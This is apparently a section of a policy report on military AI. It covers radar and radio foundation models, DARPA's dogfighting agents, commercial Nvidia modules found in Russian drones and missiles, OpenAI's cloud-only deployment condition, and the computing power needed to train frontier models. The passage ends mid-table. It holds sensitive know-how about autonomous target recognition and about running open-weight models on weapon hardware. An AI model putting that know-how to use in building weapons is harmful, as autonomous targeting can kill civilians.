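The Air Force Research Laboratory started from a commercial model, DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta had trained on web images. In *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, Inkawhich (2025) continued training DINOv2 on about 110,000 unlabelled radar images. DINOv2 learns by producing similar descriptions of differently cropped and altered copies of the same picture, without having to reconstruct hidden parts. Inkawhich kept this method and chose alterations that suit radar. A second version also learned from about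 68,000 images in ATRNet-STAR, a radar dataset of civilian vehicles.

The table gives average accuracy on ten vehicle-recognition tasks. In the middle column, the network stays fixed, and the program gives each new image the class of the most similar labelled image. In the last column, training adjusts the whole network for each task.

| Model | Fixed network | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 as released | 29.5% | 70.5% |
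| SARATR-X | 43.2% | 75.1% |
| DINOv2 with 110,000 radar images | 61.6% | 74.4% |
| DINOv2 with ATRNet-STAR added | 79.6% | 79.1% |

The Air Force model far outperforms SARATR-X when the network is fixed, which is useful on equipment that cannot retrain a model. After full fine-tuning, SARATR-X is slightly ahead of the version of the Air Force model trained without ATRNet-STAR. Its lead comes entirely from one task, in which all the training images are simulated and all the test images are real. That task matters to armed forces because they often have to recognise vehicles they have never been able to image with their own radar. The last row overstates the model's performance, because seven of the ten tasks come from ATRNet-STAR and the model had already seen unlabelled images from that collection, though not the test images.

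None of these models is reliable when conditions change. In one task, models trained on images with simple backgrounds were tested on images with complex ones, and none reached 48% accuracy in any of Inkawhich's tests.

The Chinese group that built SARATR-X also published ATRNet-STAR, so the Air Force's best model was trained on images from a Chinese military university. SARATR-X was trained partly on images from the Air Force laboratory. In unclassified research, at least, the two sides use some of the same network designs and training data. Neither paper says that an armed force uses its model in operations.

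### Earth imagery and radio signals

The civilian model AlphaEarth Foundations differs more from the standard vision transformer than either of these military models does. Researchers at Google and Google DeepMind built it to map crops, forests and changes in land use, among other things (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, *AlphaEarth Foundations*, 2025). It combines data from several kinds of sensor into a 64-byte summary of each ten-metre square of land over a chosen period, such as a year.

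AlphaEarth has a small input network for each sensor, which converts the measurements into a common format. The core of the model then runs three operations in parallel, exchanging results after every block: attention across space, attention across time, and convolutions that preserve fine detail. Attention and convolution are both standard operations, although this combination is new. During training, the model has to reproduce the sensors' measurements from its summaries, so the summaries must retain what each sensor recorded. Each summary covers a ten-metre square, which is too coarse for recognising a tank. In 15 mapping tests, AlphaEarth's error was on average about 24% lower than that of the next-best method, but the advantage shrank to about 4% with one labelled example per class.

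Raw radio signals are even less like photographs. A receiver records each sample of a wave as two numbers, called I and Q, which together give the wave's strength and its phase, or position in the cycle. If I is 3 and Q is 4, the strength is 5 and the phase is about 53 degrees. A model that treats I and Q like ordinary pixel values can lose the relationship between them.

In *Radio-FM*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2026) adapted a transformer to such data. They cut the I and Q series into patches of eight samples and applied attention along each series separately. A small extra attention step then passed information between the two. During pretraining, they hid 60% of the patches, choosing different ones in each series, so the network could often use Q to reconstruct a missing part of I and vice versa. They list about 20 million recordings from 15 datasets in the pretraining collection.

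In the researchers' tests, hiding the same patches in both series lowered average accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, and removing the exchange between the series lowered it by 0.8 points. The training objective therefore mattered more than the change to the network, as it did in SARATR-X-v2.

Radio-FM can classify radar waveforms and recognise individual transmitters by small flaws in their hardware. Recognising transmitters could help a navy follow a particular ship by its radar. One author works for China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company that makes military radars, and the others are at universities and a civilian institute. The datasets are for research, so the results do not show how well the model would work against an enemy who tries to disguise a signal.

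Not every model in this field is a transformer. *SAMBA* (2026) describes a foundation model for radar target recognition built on Mamba, a recurrent-style network design that does not use attention. University researchers in the United States had already published Mamba, so a military that adopted it would still be using an open design.

### Whether larger models and more data help

The largest public test on satellite imagery comes from the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. Wickrema, Mace and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models*, assembled more than a million images from the satellite company Maxar, with over a quadrillion pixels in total. They trained a vision transformer with 1.8 billion parameters on samples of different sizes, from 5,000 images to the full million, and looked for a scaling law of this form:

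L(N) = A + B/N^a

L is the model's error in reconstructing hidden parts of an image, N is the number of images, and A is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The reported exponent, a, is 0.03. If that figure is accurate, ten times as many images would reduce the error above A by about 7%, and halving it would take about ten billion times as many.

The estimate is fragile. It uses only three of the six training runs, because the other three got stuck early at a high error. A fit to all six explains 18% of the variation. The researchers also calculated the exponent from the total error without subtracting A, the part that more data cannot remove. If A is large, the rest of the error falls faster than the exponent suggests. The study is reasonable evidence that error fell slowly as data increased in the runs that worked, but it does not establish a scaling law as dependable as those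 for language models.

Models with between 86 million and 1.8 billion parameters reached almost the same error on the same data. However, Wickrema and colleagues gave every model the same number of training steps, so the larger ones saw less data per parameter and may have needed longer training. This result is a reason not to buy a larger model without more data to train it on, but larger models might still do better with more data and longer training.

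Radar results support the same conclusion. In Inkawhich's tests with a fixed network, a public model with 6.7 billion parameters averaged 34.4%, compared with 29.5% for an older one with 86 million. Adding 68,000 relevant radar images to the smaller network's training raised its score by 18 points. A public model trained on about 500 million satellite photographs did worse on radar than one of the same size trained on web images, perhaps because a network learns more about landscapes than about individual objects from satellite photographs.

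For radio signals, making a model larger soon stops helping when there are plenty of labels. Zhou and colleagues trained five versions of Radio-FM. With all the labels, average accuracy rose from 72.3% at 2.4 million parameters to 77.5% at 17 million, then hardly changed in the larger versions. The table shows the three largest versions. Its averages for few labels are calculated from the published scores on the 15 test sets, with 10 or 100 examples per class or, in some sets, per noise level.

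| Parameters | All labels | 100 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 77.5% | 65.3% | 48.9% |
| 52 million | 77.7% | 66.2% | 50.1% |
| 115 million | 77.8% | 66.1% | 51.0% |

The paper says that accuracy with few labels rises steadily with model size. Its detailed scores support this at ten examples but not at 100, where the largest model is no better than the next largest. The paper's summary shows more growth at 100 examples, apparently because some entries repeat scores from another experiment. Noise in the signals probably explains some of the limit, since it can make two kinds of transmission impossible to tell apart.

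Existing tests can also be too easy to show the benefits of scale. On a ship-detection test, SARATR-X-v2 came within 0.2 points of RingMoE. RingMoE was trained on 400 million satellite images, over a thousand times as many as the Chinese university used for SARATR-X-v2. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the leading methods are close to the maximum score on this test. A harder one might show a larger difference.

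Sensor models therefore respond to scale in some of the same ways as language models, but the published ones are much smaller, and suitable training data runs out sooner. MITRE ran each of its data-scaling experiments on a single server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. A state with its own satellites or listening posts could train such a model without a frontier data centre, and its private archive might give it an advantage that a company could not easily match.

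### Project Maven's image recognition

Project Maven is the best-known American programme for image recognition, but little about its networks is public. In the April 2017 memorandum that created it, the Pentagon directed the project to start with drone video from the campaign against Islamic State, because analysts had far more footage than they could watch. The project had people label objects in the video and trained networks to find similar objects.

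Google was one of Project Maven's contractors. In 2018 the company said it was providing tools from TensorFlow, its open-source software for building neural networks, for use on unclassified data. After employees protested, it did not renew the contract. Convolutional networks were the usual choice for finding objects in images at the time, and nothing public suggests that Maven needed a different kind of network. Maven's labelled military footage was much harder to obtain than its software.

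In 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, took over Maven's work on image recognition. There appears to be no public description of the design, size or training data of the NGA's current models. Reports on the Maven Smart System do not provide one, because they do not distinguish these models from the language models the system now also uses.

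MITRE's study is the closest public evidence of what contractors build for this kind of imagery. MITRE did part of the work under US government contracts. All the networks were vision transformers. One version received the number of metres that each pixel covers, so that it could relate size in the image to size on the ground. Another used attention windows that rotate and change size, because a ship or aircraft seen from above can point in any direction. Other researchers had already published both adaptations. The labels came from the public map OpenStreetMap, which an algorithm matched to the images. This works for roads and buildings, but an agency would still need its own analysts to label missile launchers.

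The NGA may have gone further in secret. Unlike the NSA, which reportedly depends on Mythos, it has not been reported to depend on any one commercial model. The public record is better evidence about Maven's early years than about the agency's present systems.

### What the PLA requests for its sensors

Probasco and colleagues describe a number of Chinese sensor requests, few of which name a method. Most specify a task, such as recognising submarines from sonar, making three-dimensional images of small underwater objects or removing background clutter from a missile's sensor data. Others set a performance target, such as tracking at least 350 vehicles at once. The study does not indicate which network should do this tracking.

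The techniques named in the requests are familiar ones. One buyer wanted an "optical convolutional neural network target recognition classifier", which most likely means a convolutional network for ordinary camera images. Engineers also experiment with chips that calculate with light, so the phrase could refer to unusual hardware. Another buyer wanted to detect and analyse ultra-shortwave radio signals with weak supervision, a method of training on incomplete or approximate labels. For example, an analyst might label an hour-long recording as containing a certain signal without marking each time it occurs, which takes much less work.

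Many requests concern data fusion, the combination of measurements from several sensors. Suppose a radar satellite detects a ship at noon and a camera satellite photographs one 40 kilometres away two hours later. The software has to determine whether they are the same ship, which would have had to average 20 kilometres an hour to cover that distance. It can use neural networks to recognise the ship in each image and long-established statistical methods to compare speed, heading, size and shape. The most ambitious requests are for software that would combine data from drone cameras, thermal sensors and satellites, including foreign-owned ones.

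In the requests about space, Probasco and colleagues could not always tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or a conventional calculation of a satellite's orbit. The notices date from 2023 and 2024, so they cannot show whether PLA units have since adopted models like SARATR-X. The university had reason to recommend a change, at least for radar, because in its 2024 comparison a standard vision transformer reached 65.8% accuracy with five examples per class, while a convolutional network with the same two stages of pretraining reached 54.7%. Convolutional networks remain attractive on small computers, such as those on drones.

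## Models that run on drones and aircraft

A drone that loses its radio link over enemy territory cannot use a model in a data centre, so the software that recognises objects and steers has to run on a computer that the aircraft can lift and power. Engineers therefore use networks far smaller than a frontier model, and some of these are not transformers. This is the strongest argument that military systems differ technically from commercial language models.

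### Limits on memory, speed and power

A computer has to keep a model's weights in memory while it runs the model:

memory for the weights = parameters × bytes per parameter

To save space, developers can round each weight to 4 bits, or half a byte, though this usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. A model with a trillion parameters then needs 500 gigabytes. A computer module for use in the field typically holds tens of gigabytes or less. In 2026, Ukrainian investigators found one with 16 gigabytes in a Russian cruise missile, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*. Storing the trillion-parameter model's weights alone would take 32 modules of that size.

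Reading the weights also takes time. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to fetch the parameters it uses from memory. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can fetch per second, therefore caps the speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

The table assumes 4-bit weights and a module that can read 100 gigabytes a second. In a dense model, every token uses every parameter. The mixture-of-experts example has the dimensions of DeepSeek-V3.

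| Model | Memory for the weights | Read per token | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, dense | 500 GB | 500 GB | 1 token every 5 seconds |
| 671 billion parameters, 37 billion in use | 336 GB | 18.5 GB | 5 tokens a second |
| 20 billion parameters, dense | 10 GB | 10 GB | 10 tokens a second |
| 2 billion parameters, dense | 1 GB | 1 GB | 100 tokens a second |

The two largest models need more memory than the missile's module has. Even with enough memory, they would run too slowly to steer the missile.

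Power is also scarce. If a small drone draws 200 watts in flight and its battery lasts 30 minutes, adding a 20-watt computer would shorten the flight to about 27 minutes. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that can draw 700 watts, would shorten it to less than 7 minutes, even ignoring its weight.

The drone could instead send its video to a data centre and wait for instructions. If the answer took half a second, a drone flying at 30 metres a second would move 15 metres before receiving it. An enemy can also jam the link or attack the data centre. Defense One gives the example of an Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain that Iran targeted.

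### What runs on board

Most onboard systems divide the work among several small programs. A detector, usually a compact convolutional network or vision transformer, finds objects in camera or radar images and returns a position, category and confidence score for each. SARATR-X, the Chinese radar model, has 66 million parameters. At one byte each, they take up 66 megabytes, less than half a percent of the memory on the missile's module. A detector handles a whole image in one pass, so it avoids the repeated reading of weights that slows a language model.

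Detections are unsteady. A car may vanish behind a tree for a second, or the detector may put it in the wrong place. A tracking filter predicts where the object should be and corrects the prediction with each new measurement:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K = prediction variance / (prediction variance + measurement variance)

Suppose the filter predicts that a car is 100 metres along a road, with a typical error of 2 metres, and the camera measures it at 110 metres, with a typical error of 3 metres. The variances are the squares of these errors, so K is 4 / (4 + 9), or about 0.31, and the new estimate is about 103 metres. This is a simple form of the Kalman filter, which dates from 1960. It contains no neural network and needs very little computing power.

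A control policy turns the estimated situation into movements of the rudder, throttle and other controls. Engineers can write the rules by hand or train a network by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where it can crash thousands of times without damaging a real aircraft.

### How an AI agent learned to dogfight

The best-documented military control policies fly fighter aircraft. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) set out to build pilots' trust in AI through dogfights, close-range fights between aircraft within sight of each other. The programme began in simulation. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight companies entered agents in a knockout tournament. In 2020 the winning agent beat an expert human pilot.

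Lockheed Martin's agent came second. Its developers' paper, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), describes three control policies, each for a different kind of situation, and a selector that switched between them. The policies operated the simulated F-16's controls 50 times a second. Each was a network with a single hidden layer of 12,288 neurons. If such a network takes in about 50 numbers, it has roughly 700,000 parameters, less than a millionth as many as a trillion-parameter model.

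The agents scored by pointing the nose of their aircraft at the opponent. The simulated gun worked at distances of 500 to 3,000 feet, within a cone only 2 degrees wide, and caused damage at this rate:

damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) / 2,500

An untrained agent hardly ever gets an opponent into such a narrow cone, so it would have had almost no successes to learn from. The team used its knowledge of air combat to add smaller rewards for progress towards a good position. Each of the three policies had different rewards, so each learned to fight differently. The learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, was already public. It also rewards an agent for varying its actions, which keeps the agent from settling too early on a mediocre tactic.

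The agent beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course 5–0. However, the simulator gave it the opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and remaining health, most of which a human pilot has to work out by looking. The result shows that a small network can outmanoeuvre an expert when it has perfect information, which it would rarely have in a war.

### The X-62A flights

ACE then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test new flight software. The Defense Department's information centre CSIAC reports in *DoD Artificial Intelligence Agents Successfully Pilot Fighter Jet* that AI agents flew it in 12 tests in December 2022. Agents from the Air Force Research Laboratory fought beyond visual range, and ACE's agents flew dogfights. All the opponents were simulated. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some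 differences from the simulation results.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024) writes in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have closed that distance in 1.1 seconds. An agent that makes 50 decisions a second could make 57 in that time, while a language model limited to 10 tokens a second could produce 11.

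Safety pilots on board could switch off the AI, but they never had to during the dogfights. Kohler does not report who won, so the flights are better evidence of safe control than of skill in combat. The programme made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Much of the specialised work therefore went into the software around the agents, which connected them safely to the aircraft.

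One of the agents had an unusual network. Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, recounts that a team from the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) trained a liquid time-constant network to fly the aircraft within six months. This is a recurrent network in which each neuron has a time constant that sets how quickly it responds to new input. The constant changes with the situation:

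effective time constant = τ / (1 + τ × f)

τ is the neuron's basic time constant, and f is a number the network calculates from its current state and input. If τ is one second, the neuron responds over one second when f is 0 and over half a second when f is 1. The network can therefore react slowly in steady flight and quickly in a sharp turn. It has no attention, so strictly speaking its architecture differs from a language model's. But it came from published university research, and the Air Force did not keep it secret.

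Search, an Air Force test pilot, also explains how much these tests differed from war. The agent received the opponent's data directly, in fewer than 100 numbers, so it did not have to find the other aircraft. Real sensors can produce megabits of data every second, and some of it is wrong. Warning receivers report threats that aren't there, and infrared cameras lose targets that don't stand out against the sky.

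Later tests have closed part of this gap. In April 2026, an agent on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a target, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. In August, Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) announced 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live target over eight flights. The company wrote that the agent used "targeting information" from the sensor, so the agent may have received a position estimated by other software rather than the raw images. That would be the same division between detection, tracking and control that smaller drones use.

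The school also installed an agent from an outside supplier and tested safety rules that keep any agent within set limits. If engineers can swap agents, the aircraft does not depend on one network design, much as Maven did not depend on Claude.

DARPA and the Air Force have since fitted ordinary F-16s with a kit that lets the pilot hand control to an AI agent with a switch. DARPA (2026) announced in July that one of these aircraft was flying under AI control. The F-16s will be used in a successor programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, which covers fights between groups of aircraft beyond visual range, where agents will have to act on incomplete and uncertain information. Mock dogfights at close range had become routine by September, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the new programme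 until July, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and whether pilots can trust it.

### Commercial computers in Russian weapons

Investigators in Ukraine can take apart weapons that Russia has used, including ones that failed to explode. They have repeatedly found Nvidia's Jetson modules, small computers that the company sells for robots and cameras.

The lawyer Mitch Jackson searched Ukraine's public database of foreign parts in Russian weapons and found nine Nvidia entries, covering seven kinds of weapon, among its 6,377 component records (*Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, 2026). Jackson points out that a record is not a count of weapons, so the figure is weak evidence of how common the modules are.

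The details come mainly from Ukrainian military intelligence. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* covers the agency's examination of the V2U attack drone. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) covers a version of the Shahed. *War&Sanctions* (Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, 2026) announced the find in the S-71M missile. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, described the Lancet drone in *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*.

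| Weapon | Computer | Function that examiners reported or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Lancet-3 drone | Nvidia Jetson with Nvidia software | Seeks and tracks particular objects |
| V2U drone | Jetson Orin | Navigates by comparing camera images with stored terrain; finds and attacks targets |
| Shahed-136, MS series | Jetson Orin and infrared camera | Processes video with AI |
| S-71M cruise missile | Jetson Orin NX | May use AI |
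| Molniya drone | Jetson Orin | Selects its final target |

The strongest evidence of autonomous targeting concerns the Molniya drone. On July 6, 2026, one exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian experts think that no human was steering it, because the recovered drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. It also flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.

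This shows that nobody controlled the drones by radio, but a drone that only flies to programmed coordinates needs no radio either. The contents of the computer reveal more. Ukrainian officials said the module was not encrypted, so experts could see the stored terrain images and code that listed the kinds of target the system could recognise. An operator apparently sent the drone to the petrol station, where it was supposed to pick out propane tanks by itself. A drone with a working detector can still fly badly. This one failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching its target, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

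Nvidia confirmed that the modules in the newspaper's photographs were Jetson Orins and said it did not sell them in Russia. The photographs showed two other drones from the attacks, not the one that killed the civilians. The account of the code comes from the Ukrainian side. The fact-checking site Snopes found no credible evidence against the reporting but did not rate it, because Russian forces had not confirmed it. The evidence for the missile is weaker, since investigators have publicly described only the hardware.

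Some of these abilities are also much older than modern AI, so a weapon that navigates without satellites does not necessarily use a neural network. The Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons, notes that in the 1980s American Tomahawk missiles could already navigate by matching camera images to stored pictures. Russia's Kh-101 missile does this with an Intel i386 processor, a chip from the same decade, in a unit that weighs about 20 kilograms. Today, a hobbyist's computer the size of a credit card is enough for the task.

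According to the study, similar cheap computers can also keep a drone on a target that an operator has chosen. Russia would want the more expensive Jetson to detect and classify targets without an operator. Meduza reports that both sides have used automatic lock-on widely but are still experimenting with drones that select their own targets. Ukraine is running its own tests in Crimea.

The Molfar study argues that even a 25% error rate would hardly matter if Russia launched enough drones. If three drones made independent errors at that rate, all three would be wrong less than 2% of the time. But drones with the same software tend to make the same mistakes, so a disguise that works on one may work on all of them. A drone that picks the wrong target may also hit people, and launching more drones would increase that risk.

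### Where the designs came from

Much of this technology comes from commercial or academic work. The Jetson is a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars. Lockheed trained its agent with a published algorithm in a simulator built on open-source flight software. Search describes a basic training environment for F-16 agents, written in fewer than 300 lines of Python with OpenAI's public Gymnasium package.

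*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) concludes that many AI weapons rely on models and tools from civilian research. It lists the developers and uses of 26 systems from nine countries, but not the neural networks they run. The conclusion is therefore plausible but not documented for each weapon. None of the reports on recovered drones identifies the type of network on the module either.

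Russian work on these systems also draws on academic research. According to the Molfar study, Dmitry Gavrilov of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology discussed image processing for drones and navigation without GPS in 2022. He was later named on patents for recognising military vehicles and guiding aircraft.

The parts that outsiders would struggle to copy are mostly simulators and data. According to Search, companies such as Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Boeing own detailed combat simulators that most researchers are not allowed to use. A policy trained in one of them would reflect radar and missile characteristics missing from open-source software, so it could fly much better than a public agent with an identical network.

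Secret designs are still more plausible here than among large language models, because a state could train a network with 700,000 parameters on a few ordinary chips, without a giant data centre or unusual chip orders for outsiders to notice. Several companies worked on ACE, including EpiSci and Shield AI, and the published accounts of the flights do not describe all of their agents. Classified programmes may have gone further, and little can be inferred about them from public sources.

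Cheap attack drones are a poor place for a secret network design, because some of them land intact in enemy territory. A state can encrypt the drone's computer, but Russia apparently did not encrypt the Molniya's. A secret network would be safer on an expensive aircraft that usually returns to base. It would also have to perform much better than published designs to justify the effort, and none of the public flight results requires a secret network to explain it.

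### OpenAI's cloud-only condition

OpenAI has used the limits of onboard computers as a safeguard. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the company provides its models only through the cloud, not on edge devices. OpenAI argues that this keeps them out of fully autonomous weapons, which "would require edge deployment". Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security work, wrote in a post quoted by Defense One that the condition stops anyone from integrating the models directly into weapons or sensors.

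The argument is sound for a large model and a drone that has to keep flying after it loses its link, but it is weaker when the link works. A program at a ground station could send the drone's images to a cloud model and pass the answer back, if the task allowed for the delay. A cloud model could also help to choose a target before launch, so a model can affect what a drone does without running on it.

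Besides limiting where its models run, OpenAI keeps control of its safety software, including programs that check how people use the models, and involves staff with security clearances. The contract also forbids the models to direct autonomous weapons independently, but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". That is narrower than the company's stated red line against directing autonomous weapons at all, so the technical safeguards matter more than they would under a complete ban.

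The condition also covers only the models that OpenAI supplies under the agreement. OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-20b, which EdgeRunner AI used to build its military model for laptops. At 4 bits per parameter, 20 billion parameters take up about 10 gigabytes, which would fit on the 16-gigabyte module from the Russian missile. OpenAI cannot supervise downloaded copies through a cloud connection.

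Using a smaller model lowers the barrier further. Google's smallest Gemma 4 model needs about as much computation as a 2.3-billion-parameter model. With 4-bit weights, it would read a little over a gigabyte from memory per token and could produce up to about 87 tokens a second on the module in the earlier example. That is fast enough to interpret a written order or describe a scene, though a model of this size makes many more mistakes than a frontier model.

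Vision-language-action models could give language models more direct control of an aircraft. They take in camera images and a written instruction, such as "inspect the bridge", and output movements for a robot. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, would occupy 3.5 gigabytes, and the module could run it at no more than 29 tokens a second. If each movement took seven tokens, that would be about four movements a second, whereas Lockheed's simulated pilot made 50 decisions a second. A model with half a billion parameters could reach 57 movements a second, but it would probably handle fewer instructions and unfamiliar scenes. Developers can also have a model output several movements at once, which raises the rate but leaves it slower to react to unexpected events.

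It would be more practical to have a language model make the slow decisions, such as where to search next, and a small control policy do the flying. The published examinations of Russian weapons describe terrain matching and object recognition, neither of which needs a language model. As of 2026, small language models are therefore becoming practical on drones mainly for slow decisions, while a full-size frontier model is still far too large to run on one.

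## Who has the computing power to train frontier models

A state can train a drone's control policy on a handful of ordinary chips, but training a frontier language model takes tens of thousands of the most advanced chips. A government that had secretly trained a model at least as good as the best commercial ones would have needed those chips, the electricity to run them and people who know how to use them.

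### Companies own most of the chips

Governments used to have the largest AI supercomputers, but companies have overtaken them. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, gathered public data on about 500 of these machines from 2019 to early 2025. In 2019 the leading machine was Summit, at the US Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with about 28,000 chips and a hardware cost of about $200 million. By March 2025 it was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 chips and an estimated cost of $7 billion. Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from about 40% to 80%, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7 times a year, compared with 1.9 times for the leading public ones. Over six years, that difference increases the ratio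 between them about eightfold.

The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity and relies on public sources, so a classified machine would probably be missing. Pilz and colleagues think the dataset covers governments better than companies because governments are more open about their projects, which is true of science laboratories but hardly of intelligence agencies.

The research group Epoch AI now estimates ownership from chip sales, a method that is harder for a secret buyer to evade because the chips still count towards the maker's revenue. Epoch AI attributes 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, up from 63% in early 2024. It has no complete breakdown of the rest, which includes smaller cloud companies, Chinese buyers and the US national laboratories. "Sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United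 States support, made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that companies appear to own most of them. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, governments and their partners announced more data centres and other sovereign AI infrastructure between January and March 2026 than in all of 2024.

Analysts usually measure such fleets in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Musk's SpaceXAI. Epoch AI puts it at about 1.5 million H100 equivalents and 1,246 megawatts. The next four largest also belong to companies. Epoch AI bases these estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements, and reports in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about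 80% of the time.

### What a frontier model costs to train

The largest single training run to date drew more than 100 megawatts, according to Poleg's chart *Frontier training power draw*, which is based on Epoch AI's data. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg calculates from the same source that the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023.

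The number of chips depends on how long the developer is willing to wait:

chip-days = operations / (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 86,400)

An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second at the precision common in training, and Pilz and colleagues assume that training achieves 40% of that peak. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which is 29 days on 100,000 H100s or nearly ten months on 10,000. The largest runs of 2026 are probably several times bigger, though newer chips do more operations with the same electricity.

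Developing a frontier model also takes much more computing than the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final runs behind released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and basic research. A competitor who learns from the leader what works can therefore reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. So a secret model that matches last year's best commercial model is far more plausible than one that is ahead of commercial models, because a programme in the lead has nobody to copy and must pay for its own failed experiments.

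Staying in the lead is expensive too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 17 times as many as two years earlier. About half of its computing that year went to research and development, and the rest served users. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A secret rival spending at half that rate would need about $20 billion a year, roughly a quarter of what Congress gave the US National Intelligence Program in 2024.

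### What US government laboratories have

The largest public machine that Pilz and colleagues found was El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. It cost about $600 million and had the performance of about 44,000 H100s, or 22% of that of the original Colossus. It is used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons.

The Energy Department is adding machines for AI under its Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The programme connects the department's supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data so that researchers can use AI in science, energy and national security. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes two machines for Argonne National Laboratory: Equinox, with 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and Solstice, with 100,000. A Blackwell chip is roughly 2.4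 times as fast as an H100, so Solstice would equal about 240,000 H100s. The department expected Equinox in 2026, but Argonne's *Next-Generation AI Systems*, an undated page, describes both as still in planning.

| Machine | H100 equivalents | Shortest time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, Lawrence Livermore | 44,000 | 66 days |
| Solstice, Argonne (planned) | 240,000 | 12 days |
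| Colossus 2, SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 2 days |

These training times assume that one run uses the whole machine and is as efficient as a commercial run, which is optimistic for El Capitan. Even so, the US government could probably train a large language model on a computer it already owns if it stopped the computer's other work for a few months. It could not also run the many experiments that a frontier developer runs beforehand.

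Argonne plans to use commercial methods as well as commercial chips. Researchers will use Nvidia's Megatron-Core to train "new frontier models" for open science, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*. Megatron-Core is published software for training transformers on many chips.

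The mission's budget is less clear. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, says the mission redirects the department's existing resources and started without extra money. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) gave a much larger figure in July. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) says that in November the mission's chief, Darío Gil, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to it. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year.

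Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies are also giving the Genesis Mission's consortium $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). That is about as much as Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in three weeks. Genesis is public, so it reveals little about classified machines, but it shows that the department responsible for America's nuclear weapons depends on commercial suppliers for its most ambitious AI work.

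### How visible a secret programme would be

Researchers who study possible AI treaties have examined how a state might hide a large data centre from its rivals. The table applies their findings to a month-long run of 10^26 operations.

| Need | Rough amount | How visible |
|---|---|---|
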